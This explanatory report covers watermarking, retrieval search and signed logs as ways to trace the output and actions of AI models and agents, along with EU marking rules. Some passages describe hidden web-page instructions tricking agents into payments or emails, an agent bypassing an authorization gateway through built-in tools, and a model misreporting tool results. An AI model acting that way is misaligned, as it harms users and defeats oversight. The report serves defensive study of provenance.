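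The detector checks each run of four consecutive actions regardless of its position in the log, so one missing action affects at most four runs and the rest of the log stays usable. To judge whether a score is high, the detector recomputes it with 1,000 random keys. If the real key scores higher than all of them, the p-value is about 0.001. This works even when an agent repeats itself, because the repetition affects the scores of all the keys.

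The researchers tested SeqWM with three small open models on ToolBench, ALFWorld and OASIS, a social media simulation. The p-value was 0.001 in eight of the nine combinations of model and test environment, and 0.010 in the other. However, the paper's expected score for ToolBench implies at least 386 marked actions, while each task allowed at most six steps. The results show that SeqWM can identify an agent from a long record, but not that it can do so from one task.

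An and colleagues say that SeqWM preserves the agent's usefulness, but they report no task success rates, and one setting in their appendix makes the claim doubtful. Before applying the watermark, the software raises every action's probability to at least 0.2. Suppose an agent chooses among ten tools and gives the right one a probability of 0.95. The software raises each of the other nine to 0.2, so after rescaling, the right tool's probability is only about 0.35, even before the watermark adds its own bias. An agent with this setting would probably fail many tasks that it could otherwise complete.

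### Missing steps and renamed tools

Ji and colleagues compared the schemes on the same ToolBench logs, each of which pooled the actions of 20 tasks. They ran AgentMark's published code and their own version of SeqWM. They also tested a new scheme that sorts tools into 100 groups by meaning and marks the choice of group, so renaming a tool from `get_weather` to `fetch_forecast` usually doesn't affect the mark. The table shows the share of logs in which each detector found the mark when the actions came from Qwen2.5-3B.

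| Log | AgentMark, 64-bit message | AgentMark, 16-bit message | SeqWM | Groups by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 97% | 100% | 78% |
| 30% of steps missing | 36% | 88% | 91% | 48% |
| Tools renamed | 0% | 63% | 5% | 53% |

The last two columns show results at a 1% false positive rate. AgentMark's chance of a false match is far lower, so the table understates how well it would do at 1%. Its results depend heavily on message length, because seven of the 30 logs had too little entropy to hold 64 bits.

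SeqWM still works well when steps are missing but fails when someone renames the tools, because the detector can no longer match the history. Marking groups of tools with similar meanings solves much of that problem but loses about half the signal. It also changes the agent's behaviour: on ToolBench, agents with this watermark took the unmarked agent's first choice in 72% to 83% of steps. The simulated tools returned no real results, so the experiment couldn't measure how many tasks would have failed because of the other choices.

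AgentMark is also sensitive to changes in the rest of the log. In their own stress test on ALFWorld, Huang and colleagues reworded the descriptions of what the agent saw without changing the facts. When they asked the model for probabilities again, the model chose the same action in 49% of steps, and the verifier recovered the right bits in 17%.

### How many actions a mark needs

The minimum of 6.6 bits of entropy for reliable detection at 1% false positives also applies to a behavioural watermark that preserves the action probabilities. A choice among four actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has 1.36 bits of entropy, so the detector needs at least five such choices.

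AgentMark needs more because, in this example, it uses the hidden message in only 40% of steps, with two bits each time, for an average of 0.8 bits per step. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows as an agent becomes more certain. The figures apply when the verifier is checking for one known message.

| Action probabilities | Entropy per step | Fewest steps for any such scheme | Steps with AgentMark |
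|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.25 | 2 bits | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 bits | 5 | 9 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 15 | 34 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 83 | 333 |

In the AgentMark experiments with DeepSeek-Chat, ToolBench tasks carried an average of 4.9 hidden bits, too few for reliable detection from one task. Standard ALFWorld tasks, which take more steps, carried an average of 25.5. A verifier who doesn't know the message in advance needs enough bits to recover it, plus about seven more to keep false positives below 1%. An 8-bit identification number therefore requires about 15 bits, or three ToolBench tasks, and a 128-bit number requires about 28 tasks.

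A biased scheme can get around this limit only by changing how the agent acts. In the last row of the table, adding 2 to the unlikely action's score would raise its probability from 1% to 7%. If that action is deleting a customer's files, no company should accept the added risk for the sake of a watermark. For important decisions, most companies would want the agent to take its best option every time, which leaves no entropy for a watermark.

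### Who could check the mark

The detector needs to know which actions the agent could have taken, as well as the one it took. A bank that receives a payment instruction sees only that action and doesn't know whether the agent could also have asked for confirmation, chosen another account or done nothing. It therefore can't work out which options the watermark key made more likely. Even if the bank knew the alternatives, one action would be too little evidence to detect the watermark.

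AgentMark requires even more information, because the verifier needs the probability list for every step and the exact context in which the model wrote it. Asking the model again doesn't reliably reproduce the list, as the rewording test showed. In practice, only the company that runs the agent will have these records, and it can already look up what its agent did. If outsiders need proof, the company can give them a signed log of the actions.

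A social network is a better candidate for outside detection because it knows which actions are possible and sees hundreds of them from each account. With a company's watermark key, it could use a method like Agent Guide to test whether an account is run by that company's agent. But the company would have to provide the key, and people who build agents to spread disinformation are unlikely to do so.

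A positive result also doesn't prove that the agent took the actions in a log. Ji and colleagues forged logs by copying steps from a marked agent into new sequences. The detector accepted 76% to 98% of the forgeries, depending on the model, about the same rate as for the agent's real logs. Secret groupings of the actions stopped most attempts to forge a mark with entirely new actions, but did not protect against this copying.

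Some companies mainly want to know whether a competitor is secretly reselling their agent. For this purpose, Zou and colleagues propose leaving ordinary actions unmarked and testing the suspected service directly. The owner sends it a normal-looking request with a secret code hidden in details such as a budget or a date. If the service runs on the owner's agent, the agent's software detects the code and responds with a recognisable sequence of actions. In a test, none of 10,000 ordinary requests triggered this response. The method therefore doesn't make the agent worse for ordinary users, but it leaves their emails and payments unmarked.

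## Detection by searching a provider's stored outputs

In retrieval-based detection, a provider keeps a copy of everything its model writes and searches the copies for a match when someone submits a suspicious essay. A company that runs an agent can similarly check its own records to see what the agent did.

The software copies each answer after the model has finished writing it, so the method can't lower the answer's quality. Generated programs pass as many tests as they would without the method, and repeated answers vary as much. The search also works at temperature zero, where a distribution-preserving watermark adds no detectable signal. The main drawbacks are privacy risks and false matches.

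### How the search works

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this method as a defense against rewording in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained a model called DIPPER to reword whole paragraphs, and it greatly weakened the green list and most of the other detectors they tried. Rewording keeps most of a text's meaning, so their method searches the stored outputs for text with a similar meaning.

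A small neural network, the encoder, turns each output into a vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. To check a text with vector y′, the software compares it with every stored vector yᵢ and keeps the best score:

score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 for an exact copy and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The provider reports a match if the highest score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more reworded texts but also flags more human texts that happen to resemble a stored one.

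The researchers also tried BM25, an older search formula that scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for 300-token answers to questions, with 3,000 outputs in the store. DIPPER produced the reworded texts by changing about 60% of the words and reordering the content.

| Detector | GPT2-XL, unedited | GPT2-XL, reworded | GPT-3.5, unedited | GPT-3.5, reworded |
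|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 55.8% | – | – |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| Stored outputs, by meaning | 100% | 87.7% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Stored outputs, by words | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 96.2% |

Searching by words worked better than searching by meaning, probably because even heavy rewording keeps names and technical terms. For example, when DIPPER reworded a passage about a damaged warship, it kept "HMS New Zealand", "twenty-five shells" and "rigging".

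In the largest test, the store held 15 million outputs. The word search caught 97.3% of reworded texts in the style of Project Gutenberg's books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. In a store of 2 million outputs, it caught less than a quarter of reworded texts when given only 20 tokens, and the rate began to level off at about 50 tokens. All the tests used prose, so they don't show how well the method works on code.

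Someone can also reword a text several times. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of rewording cut the accuracy of stored-output search by 75%. The reworded texts may not have kept their original meaning, in which case finding no match was arguably correct.

*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists stored outputs among the effective defences against rewording, but the comparison with classifiers is out of date. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the commercial classifier Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text, and that it stayed largely accurate when tools were used to disguise AI text.

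A store still has one advantage over classifiers: it doesn't depend on a model's style, so it can cover new models as long as the provider keeps recording outputs. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that detection by trained classifiers collapsed when a new generation of models arrived.

Both methods need a threshold that suits the texts people check. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a threshold meant to give 1% false positives wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones.

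### Predictable text is easy to find but proves little

Searching stored outputs seems most useful for code, because watermarks work so poorly on it. A search finds an exact copy of a short function as easily as an exact copy of an essay.

A match is evidence of copying only if the person was unlikely to write the same thing independently. The function that averages a list of prices has about 6 bits of entropy. If that means 64 equally likely versions, a programmer who writes it unaided has a 1 in 64 chance of matching any particular stored output. If 100 users have asked for the same function, the chance of matching at least one of their answers is 79%. The same problem affects short factual answers and stock phrases. Krishna and colleagues say that detection may be impossible for very short outputs and for tasks with few possible answers, such as translating a single sentence.

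Searching stored outputs works better when the prompt contains unusual details. Almost nobody else would write a payment reminder to Ms Ortega about account 40271836, so a match in the store is strong evidence that the text came from the provider's model. A watermark can't use the name or number, because the prompt fixes both and a watermark needs choices that the prompt leaves open.

Even a correct match doesn't show that the model was the author. If a student asks a chatbot to fix the spelling in an essay, the store will contain a nearly identical essay. A watermark detector is less likely to flag that essay because, as Anthropic explains, only the few words the model corrected can carry the watermark. Models also sometimes reproduce famous texts, such as the Gettysburg Address, which then end up in the store. Krishna and colleagues suggest checking matches against the model's training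 data, but that wouldn't help with the student's private draft. To recognize the draft, the provider would have to store prompts as well and check whether the text came from the user.

### Why false matches grow with the store

Each new output is another text that a human writer could match by accident. The table assumes that a threshold gives 1% false positives with 15 million stored outputs, and that each output has the same small, independent chance of causing a false match. It shows how the false positive rate changes if the provider keeps that threshold as the store grows.

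| Stored outputs | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 15 million | 1% |
| 150 million | 10% |
| 1 billion | 49% |
| 30 billion | Nearly 100% |

These figures are too pessimistic, because many stored outputs resemble each other and add little new risk of false matches. But they show why a provider would have to keep raising the threshold as its store grows, and would therefore miss more reworded texts. Krishna and colleagues held false positives at 1% while expanding the store from 1 million outputs to 15 million. Detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the book-style texts and from 90.0% to 80.4% for the Wikipedia-style texts.

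Krishna and colleagues call this decline slight, but a large provider might produce a billion outputs a day, and 30 days of output would be 2,000 times their largest store. If detection kept falling by the same amount for each tenfold increase in the store's size, it would drop to roughly 95% for the book-style texts and 53% for the Wikipedia-style ones. This is a rough guess from two points on each curve, though *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary document search, where some set-ups lost accuracy steadily with the logarithm of the collection's size. Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that long texts rarely resemble each other closely and that better search methods exist. Testing this at full scale would probably require a provider's private records, since they estimate that generating a billion outputs would cost about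 $1 million.

Unedited copies of long texts are much easier to find. They always get a perfect score, so the provider can set a very strict threshold and still detect them in a huge store. Growth of the store therefore mainly makes reworded text harder to detect, and detecting reworded text was the original reason for the method.

A narrower search also helps. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a teacher could search only outputs from the period of an assignment. Two weeks of a large provider's outputs would still be 14 billion texts, but a university with its own chatbot licence could search only the outputs generated under it. If 20,000 students each received ten answers a day, two weeks would produce 2.8 million outputs, well within the range researchers have tested. This search would miss text that students generated with personal accounts.

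### Exact copies, fragments and meaning

A provider that only wants to find exact copies can store a cryptographic hash of each output instead of a vector. The hash is a 32-byte code that changes completely if even one comma in the text changes. Two different texts practically never have the same hash, so storing more outputs hardly raises the chance that a different text will match one of them. Identical short sentences written independently will still match.

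Storing hashes is also more private than storing text. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes a log that replaces prompts and responses with hashes, so others can confirm an exact copy without seeing the text. The protection is weaker for predictable text. If the only unknown part is an eight-digit account number, a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the one that matches. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents outsiders from doing this.

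Fingerprinting software hashes every run of, say, eight words and keeps a fixed quarter of the hashes. A 500-token output (about 375 words) would leave about 92 hashes. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, each hash has a 10% chance of surviving (0.75⁸), so about nine would still match. OpenAI's textGrain detector caught only 17% of marked passages after that much editing. If someone changes 60% of the words, as DIPPER did, probably no hashes survive, and only a search by meaning or by individual words can find the source.

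| Method | Storage for a billion outputs | A quarter of words changed | 60% of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash per output | 0.03 TB | No match | No match |
| Fragments of eight words | 0.7 TB | Several fragments match | Usually no match |
| Vectors | 1.5 TB | Usually matches | Often matches |

Many people use the same eight-word phrases, so a sensible detector would require several fragments to match the same output.

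### Storage and search time

A vector of 384 numbers at 4 bytes each takes up about 1.5 kilobytes, so the vectors for a billion outputs a day take up 1.5 terabytes. At 500 tokens per output, the text adds about 2.5 terabytes. The total is about 4 terabytes a day, which comes to 120 terabytes over 30 days or about 1.5 petabytes over a year. If people often copy single paragraphs, the provider should also store a vector for each paragraph. With five paragraphs per output, these vectors would take up 7.5 terabytes a day.

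Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's outputs would take only 5 terabytes a month, but they assumed 2 billion responses a month, a fifteenth of the number used here. A company that runs models on this scale can afford to store the larger amount.

Searching takes more engineering. In one test, software took one second to search 15 million outputs on a laptop-class processor. At that speed, searching 30 billion outputs would take more than half an hour. Providers could split the work across many machines, or use an index that finds close matches without checking every output but may miss some.

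### Outputs that nobody stores

A search can't find text that the provider never kept. Anyone can run an open model privately, and no company records the output. Each provider can also search only its own store, so a teacher checking an essay would have to send it to every company whose model the student might have used. If ten providers each had an independent false-positive rate of 1%, about 10% of human-written essays would be flagged at least once.

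Many business customers also insist that providers keep nothing. OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it does not retain their prompts or responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic, however, temporarily required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, starting in June 2026, even for customers who previously had none (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). It did so to spot misuse spread over many requests, such as hundreds of variations on a forbidden prompt.

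Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers in regulated industries found this difficult. The company developed a system that lets them hold the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A public detection service would presumably need each customer's agreement to search those records. A bank could still search its own records, for example to find out whether a report came from its AI model.

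Consumer chats are easier to search because Anthropic already stores them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) sets a five-year retention period for users who let the company train on their conversations. But a store that keeps chats for only 30 days would no longer contain an essay written two months ago. Someone who plans to cheat could also ask the provider to delete the conversation. Krishna and colleagues argue that detection justifies temporarily overriding such requests, which would mean keeping everyone's deleted chats to catch a few people.

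### A record of what users write

The strongest objection is that the provider has to keep its users' private text. *Watermarks Without Verification* reports that after Anthropic announced its watermark, some users feared it secretly identified them. Anthropic replied that the watermark contains nothing about the user or the conversation, but a store of outputs contains the conversation and often a link to an account.

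The detector can leak information even if it answers only yes or no. For example, a journalist who suspects that a company is about to close its Leeds office could write a plausible announcement and submit it. A match would suggest that someone had already drafted one. Because the search tolerates rewording, the guess doesn't have to be exact.

Krishna and colleagues recognise this risk and propose limiting the service to trusted users such as teachers, capping the number of queries and returning no search results. These limits make abuse harder, but they also prevent most people from checking a text. Those who can check must send the text to the provider, which may be unacceptable for an unpublished manuscript.

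One argument for logging is that providers already keep many of these records to monitor abuse. A provider could also use them to defend itself against a false claim that its model wrote something harmful, though a court might want proof that nobody had altered the log. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) includes logging among five methods for marking and detecting text. However, the EU's code of practice accepts it only as a supplement to other marks, according to a summary by the law firm PLMJ, *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

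For most providers, the sensible compromise is to search records they already keep for another reason, and only for long or distinctive texts. Building a permanent archive of everyone's conversations just to detect AI writing would create a large privacy risk, and people could still avoid detection by using an open model.

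## Signed records of files, commits and agent actions

If a customer complains that a company's agent paid the wrong account, the company can produce a log showing that it didn't, but the customer has to trust that nobody edited the log. A digital signature lets outsiders check that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it.

Signing, like storing outputs, happens after the model has finished, so it doesn't affect the model's choices. It can also link a single action, such as a payment, to a key, whereas a behavioural watermark can need hundreds of steps to identify an agent.

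### Signatures and hash chains

To sign records, a company generates two matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key and the contents of a file to compute a signature, which is 64 bytes long in Ed25519, a common scheme. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If even one comma in the file changes, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can make a signature that passes. A signature is so unlikely to pass by chance that nobody has to choose a false-positive rate.

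Some systems use HMAC, a faster method in which the same secret key makes and checks the authentication code. This works between parties that trust each other, but it can't prove to an outsider who made a code, because anyone able to check it could also have made it.

A signature on each record doesn't stop someone from deleting both the record and its signature. A hash chain helps because each log entry includes the hash of the one before it, so removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries leaves a hash that doesn't match.

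### One entry in an agent's log

Suppose a billing agent sends Ms Ortega the payment reminder from the earlier example. The log entry might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "number": 412,
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:30:12Z",
  "agent": "billing-agent-3",
  "tool": "send_reminder",
  "arguments_hash": "7c1e...",
  "result_hash": "e09b...",
  "previous_hash": "52fa...",
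  "signature": "b83d..."
}
```

The signature covers all the other fields, and `previous_hash` is the hash of entry 411. The company stores the arguments and the result separately, so an auditor can check the log without reading every customer's email. As with hashes of stored outputs, the software should mix a secret value into the hashes so that outsiders can't guess short arguments.

Now suppose the email gave the wrong due date, and an employee wants to hide the mistake by correcting the stored copy. Each further step in the cover-up leads to another problem:

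| What the employee changes | What exposes the change |
|---|---|
| The due date in the stored arguments | The arguments no longer match `arguments_hash` |
| `arguments_hash` as well | The signature no longer fits entry 412 |
| The signature as well, using the private key | Entry 413 contains the hash of the old entry 412 |
| Every later entry and signature as well | Only a copy of a later hash that someone else holds |

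The last row is why a company should regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside its control, which is known as anchoring.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these defences on a simulated log of 10,000 entries, without a signature on each entry. It tried an edit and a deletion at each of ten places in the log. The hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against.

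The researchers closed this gap by sealing the log in batches of 100 entries. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, represents the whole batch. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, it takes only seven hashes to prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100. With sealed batches, the system caught every edit and deletion, but it could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log only when it had also published the roots outside the company.

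The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. Plain logging already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 28 microseconds, not the 48 that the paper describes as added delay. For an agent that makes 200 calls, that adds less than a hundredth of a second. Sealing and signing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, which a company could do in the background.

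### Content Credentials on images

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body whose members include OpenAI, applies the same idea to files. When a tool creates an image, it writes a few statements about the image, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved. The tool adds a hash of the image, signs the statements and hash, and embeds the result, called a manifest, in the file. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed statements later.

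A checker can give two kinds of positive result, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). "Valid" means that neither the file nor the credential has changed since signing. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of recognised signers. A forger could create a key, sign a fake photograph and still get a "valid" result. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests.

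OpenAI began adding credentials to images from DALL-E 3 in 2024. OpenAI says supported images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API now carry both a credential and a SynthID watermark, while audio carries only a watermark. Claude attaches a credential to supported file types such as PNG, JPEG and SVG. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads the credential in the user's browser, without uploading the file. As with Claude's text watermark, a positive result shows only that Claude may have handled the file and doesn't identify the user.

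Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata, and many programs drop metadata when they convert or resize an image. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as a reason to use a watermark as well. The watermark may survive a screenshot but carries less information. C2PA advises caution about any file without a credential, but so few products conform that following this advice would mean doubting most ordinary photographs.

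### Credentials for text

Text copied from a chat window normally has no metadata, because plain text consists only of characters. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard offers three ways around this, all of which appear in Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*:

- A web page can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in its header.
- A source code file can hold the manifest or a link in a comment.
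- Plain text can hold it as a run of invisible characters at the end. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 characters called variation selectors, so each can stand for one byte of the manifest.

The invisible characters that hold a C2PA manifest come at the end of the text, so copying and pasting preserves them only if the copied passage includes the end. Encypher, the company that wrote C2PA's text specification, says the characters survive copying and pasting, but a student who copies only the first three paragraphs leaves the manifest behind. If the student copies the whole text and changes a word, the manifest remains but its hash no longer matches the text. Each invisible character takes three or four bytes in the usual encoding, so a 10-kilobyte manifest would add about 39 kilobytes to a two-sentence reply.

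In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Unicode experts Constable and Hadley (2026) also object to the method because it uses valid characters in a way the Unicode standard doesn't allow. They concede that C2PA puts the characters where they are unlikely to disrupt searching or display.

In source code, a comment is a better place for a manifest, since comments don't affect how the program runs and developers can see them. But developers edit code constantly, and after every edit the file no longer matches the hash in the manifest, so it makes more sense to sign each change.

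### Signed commits and notes about AI

Git, the most widely used tool for tracking changes to code, already works as a hash chain. It stores each set of changes as a commit and identifies it by a hash of the files, the message and the previous commit's hash. A developer can also sign the commit. If a coding agent signs with its own key, the signature can link the agent to even a one-line fix, which is far too short to watermark. If the agent uses the developer's key, the signature can't show which of them wrote the fix.

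Many projects ask contributors to disclose AI use. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* asks for an `Assisted-by: LLM` line in the commit message when an AI tool helped with the commit. It also forbids AI agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line, which a person uses to take legal responsibility for a contribution. Both lines are ordinary text that anyone can type, and `Signed-off-by` is not a cryptographic signature.

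The note originally had to name the tool and model version. In July, Corbet (2026, *coding-assistants*) circulated a patch to drop this requirement, arguing that it gave software companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". He also said that at least one maintainer was removing the notes before accepting changes. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, suggested recording how the model helped, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. A reviewer would learn more from this than from any watermark, but its accuracy depends entirely on the contributor's honesty.

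### Build attestations

Most people who use open-source software download a finished package, not the commits behind it. A build attestation is a signed statement linking the package to its source code. For example, the attestation for version 2.1.0 of Encypher's Python library contains:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| File | `c2pa_text-2.1.0.tar.gz` |
| SHA-256 hash | `89c60983...` |
| Source | Commit `748f3559...` in Encypher's public repository |
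| Build instructions | `c2pa-text.yaml` |
| Where the build ran | A machine hosted by GitHub |
| Entry in the public log | 1704046350 |

Anyone who downloads the file can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the signed statement, or attestation, which uses the in-toto format. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, links the signature to the identity of the build process and records it in a public log. Homebrew and the Python package index PyPI adopted these attestations in 2024, and Maven Central, the main package repository for Java, followed in January 2025, according to Sigstore.

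SLSA's *Build* standard grades how much protection an attestation gives. Level 1 requires only a description of the build, and the description may be unsigned. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the description so that changes made after the build can be detected. At level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing each other and from accessing the signing key.

In May 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the release process for TanStack, a collection of web-development packages, and published 84 malicious package files. All the files had valid attestations naming the right repository and build instructions, because the attackers had taken over the genuine process. SLSA (2026) argues that a platform that met level 3 would have blocked this attack. The build runs that published the packages had also ended in failure, which was a simple warning sign.

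An attestation also doesn't record whether a person or a model wrote the code. To find that out, users still need a commit signed with an agent's own key or an honest note about who wrote it.

### Who told the agent to act

A log entry that names `billing-agent-3` doesn't show who gave the agent its instructions. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes a gateway that links every tool call to a person. The user's software attaches an HMAC to each message, covering the user's identity, the session, the content, the time and a number that it never reuses. The agent must quote the latest verified message with every tool call. The gateway, which runs on a machine the agent can't access, checks what that user may do and adds its decision to a hash-chained log. The decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds.

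Unlike a plain log, the gateway can block an agent's actions. In a test with simulated bank accounts, it blocked all seven calls that attackers had tricked agents into making, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

The log is weaker as evidence against a user. The gateway holds the same HMAC keys as the users, so its operator could forge their messages. Also, if a hidden instruction in a web page makes the agent send an email the user is allowed to send, the gateway will link that email to the user's last message. The log would be accurate, even though the user didn't ask for the email.

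An agent also needs a way to check whose tool it is calling. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Several 2026 proposals would add identity checks to MCP. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) suggests that companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains issue certificates to tool servers, and that every message carry an HMAC, a timestamp and a number that prevents replay. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes an extension under which servers must prove their identity before an agent can use them. These checks would help an agent avoid impostor servers, but they don't by themselves create a lasting record of the agent's actions.

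Some model providers already sign part of an agent's work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks and Google signs the reasoning behind Gemini's tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. These signatures let the provider check its own model's output when a developer sends it back, but a bank or a court can't use them to verify who made a call.

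### Receipts for agent actions

In *Agent Receipts*, a specification by Otto Jongerius, the platform running the agent signs a receipt for each action. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses similar receipts to catch a model's false claims. If a search returns three results and the model tells the user there were five, software can detect the error by checking the receipt. This works well against a model's mistakes, but the company running the software could forge the receipts.

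Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the call should sign instead. For the payment reminder, that would be the email service. In his system, Sello:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of the input and output.
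3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.
4. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, then checks and decrypts them.

Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes, however large the request. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These times exclude the network delay of sending receipts to a real public log, but the service can send them after it has answered the agent.

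Figuera concluded that none of the seven projects he compared with Sello has the receiving service sign, but he also wrote that in one of them, Signet, MCP servers sign their responses with their own keys. Sello's bigger problem is that no service had adopted it when he wrote in May 2026. An email company, for example, gains little from issuing receipts unless customers or regulators demand them.

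### Who should keep the log

The company that runs an agent, called the operator, can record the most about what the agent does, but it also has the strongest reason to alter the record. The service that receives the agent's actions is more independent but sees only the actions sent to it. A public transparency log is a list that anyone can add entries to but nobody can secretly remove them from. It stores what operators and services submit, so it supplements their records but can't replace them.

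| | Operator's log | Receiving service's receipts | Public transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | All calls that pass through the recorder | Calls that reach that service | Whatever others submit |
| Who could write a false entry | The operator | The service | Anyone whose key the checker accepts |
| Main gap | Calls that bypass the recorder | Actions on the operator's own machines | Entries that nobody submits |
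| Measured cost per entry | 0.05 ms, 512 bytes | 0.45 ms, 467 bytes | Not measured |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal reviews if it is kept on storage that prevents overwriting. If two companies agree on an auditor in advance, they can use a transparency log or a timestamping service. The researchers recommend a public blockchain only for parties that haven't agreed on whom to trust. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

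Most companies don't need a blockchain, because they could email the latest hash to an auditor every hour for almost nothing. If someone later rewrote entries from before that email, the auditor's check would fail. How often a company anchors its log matters more than which technology it uses. If an agent makes one call a second and the company anchors every 100 entries, an intruder can rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of entries without contradicting a published hash.

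### Missing actions and stolen keys

A log can pass every check and still be incomplete. When Kodathala tested his gateway with two agent systems and left their built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools for a sensitive action without contacting the gateway, so the gateway's log had no record of it. A company has to disable every way around the gateway, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it has.

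Receipts can go missing too. If an agent deletes files on its operator's own computer, no outside service is involved to issue a receipt. A transparency log could also return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, and all ten would pass their checks. The owner can guard against a log's omissions by downloading the whole log or by having services submit receipts to several logs.

The most practical way to test whether an operator's log is complete is to compare it with independent records, much as a business checks its accounts against its bank statements. If the log shows 50 payments and the bank has receipts for 51, the operator must account for the extra payment. The comparison fails if the bank and the operator collude, or if the action involved no other party.

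A dishonest operator can record a false due date from the start, sign the entry and anchor it on time. The hash chain won't reveal the false date, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded. A receipt from the email service would expose it, because the receipt's hash would come from the message the service actually received.

Someone who steals a signing key can also produce false entries that pass every check. Public logs help the key's owner notice these entries, but only if someone watches the logs. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) recommends that software maintainers monitor the log for signatures they didn't make.

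Once the owner reports the theft, checkers need to know which signatures to reject. Figuera uses the time the public log received the entry, because the thief can write any date inside a receipt. If a thief takes a service's key on Monday and the service cancels it from Wednesday, checkers will accept receipts logged before Wednesday and reject later ones. Forgeries logged on Monday and Tuesday will still pass unless the service sets the cancellation back to Monday, which would also invalidate its genuine receipts from those two days.

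## What EU law requires for generated text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make it detectable as AI-generated. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their text watermarks to comply. Signing records, by contrast, is mostly voluntary.

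The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the article. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system and offers it under their own name. The duty also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. A mark without a means of detecting it does not comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

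### Deadlines and fines

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August. Systems launched from 2 August onwards had to comply from their first day. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, lists the regulation's publication date as 24 July.

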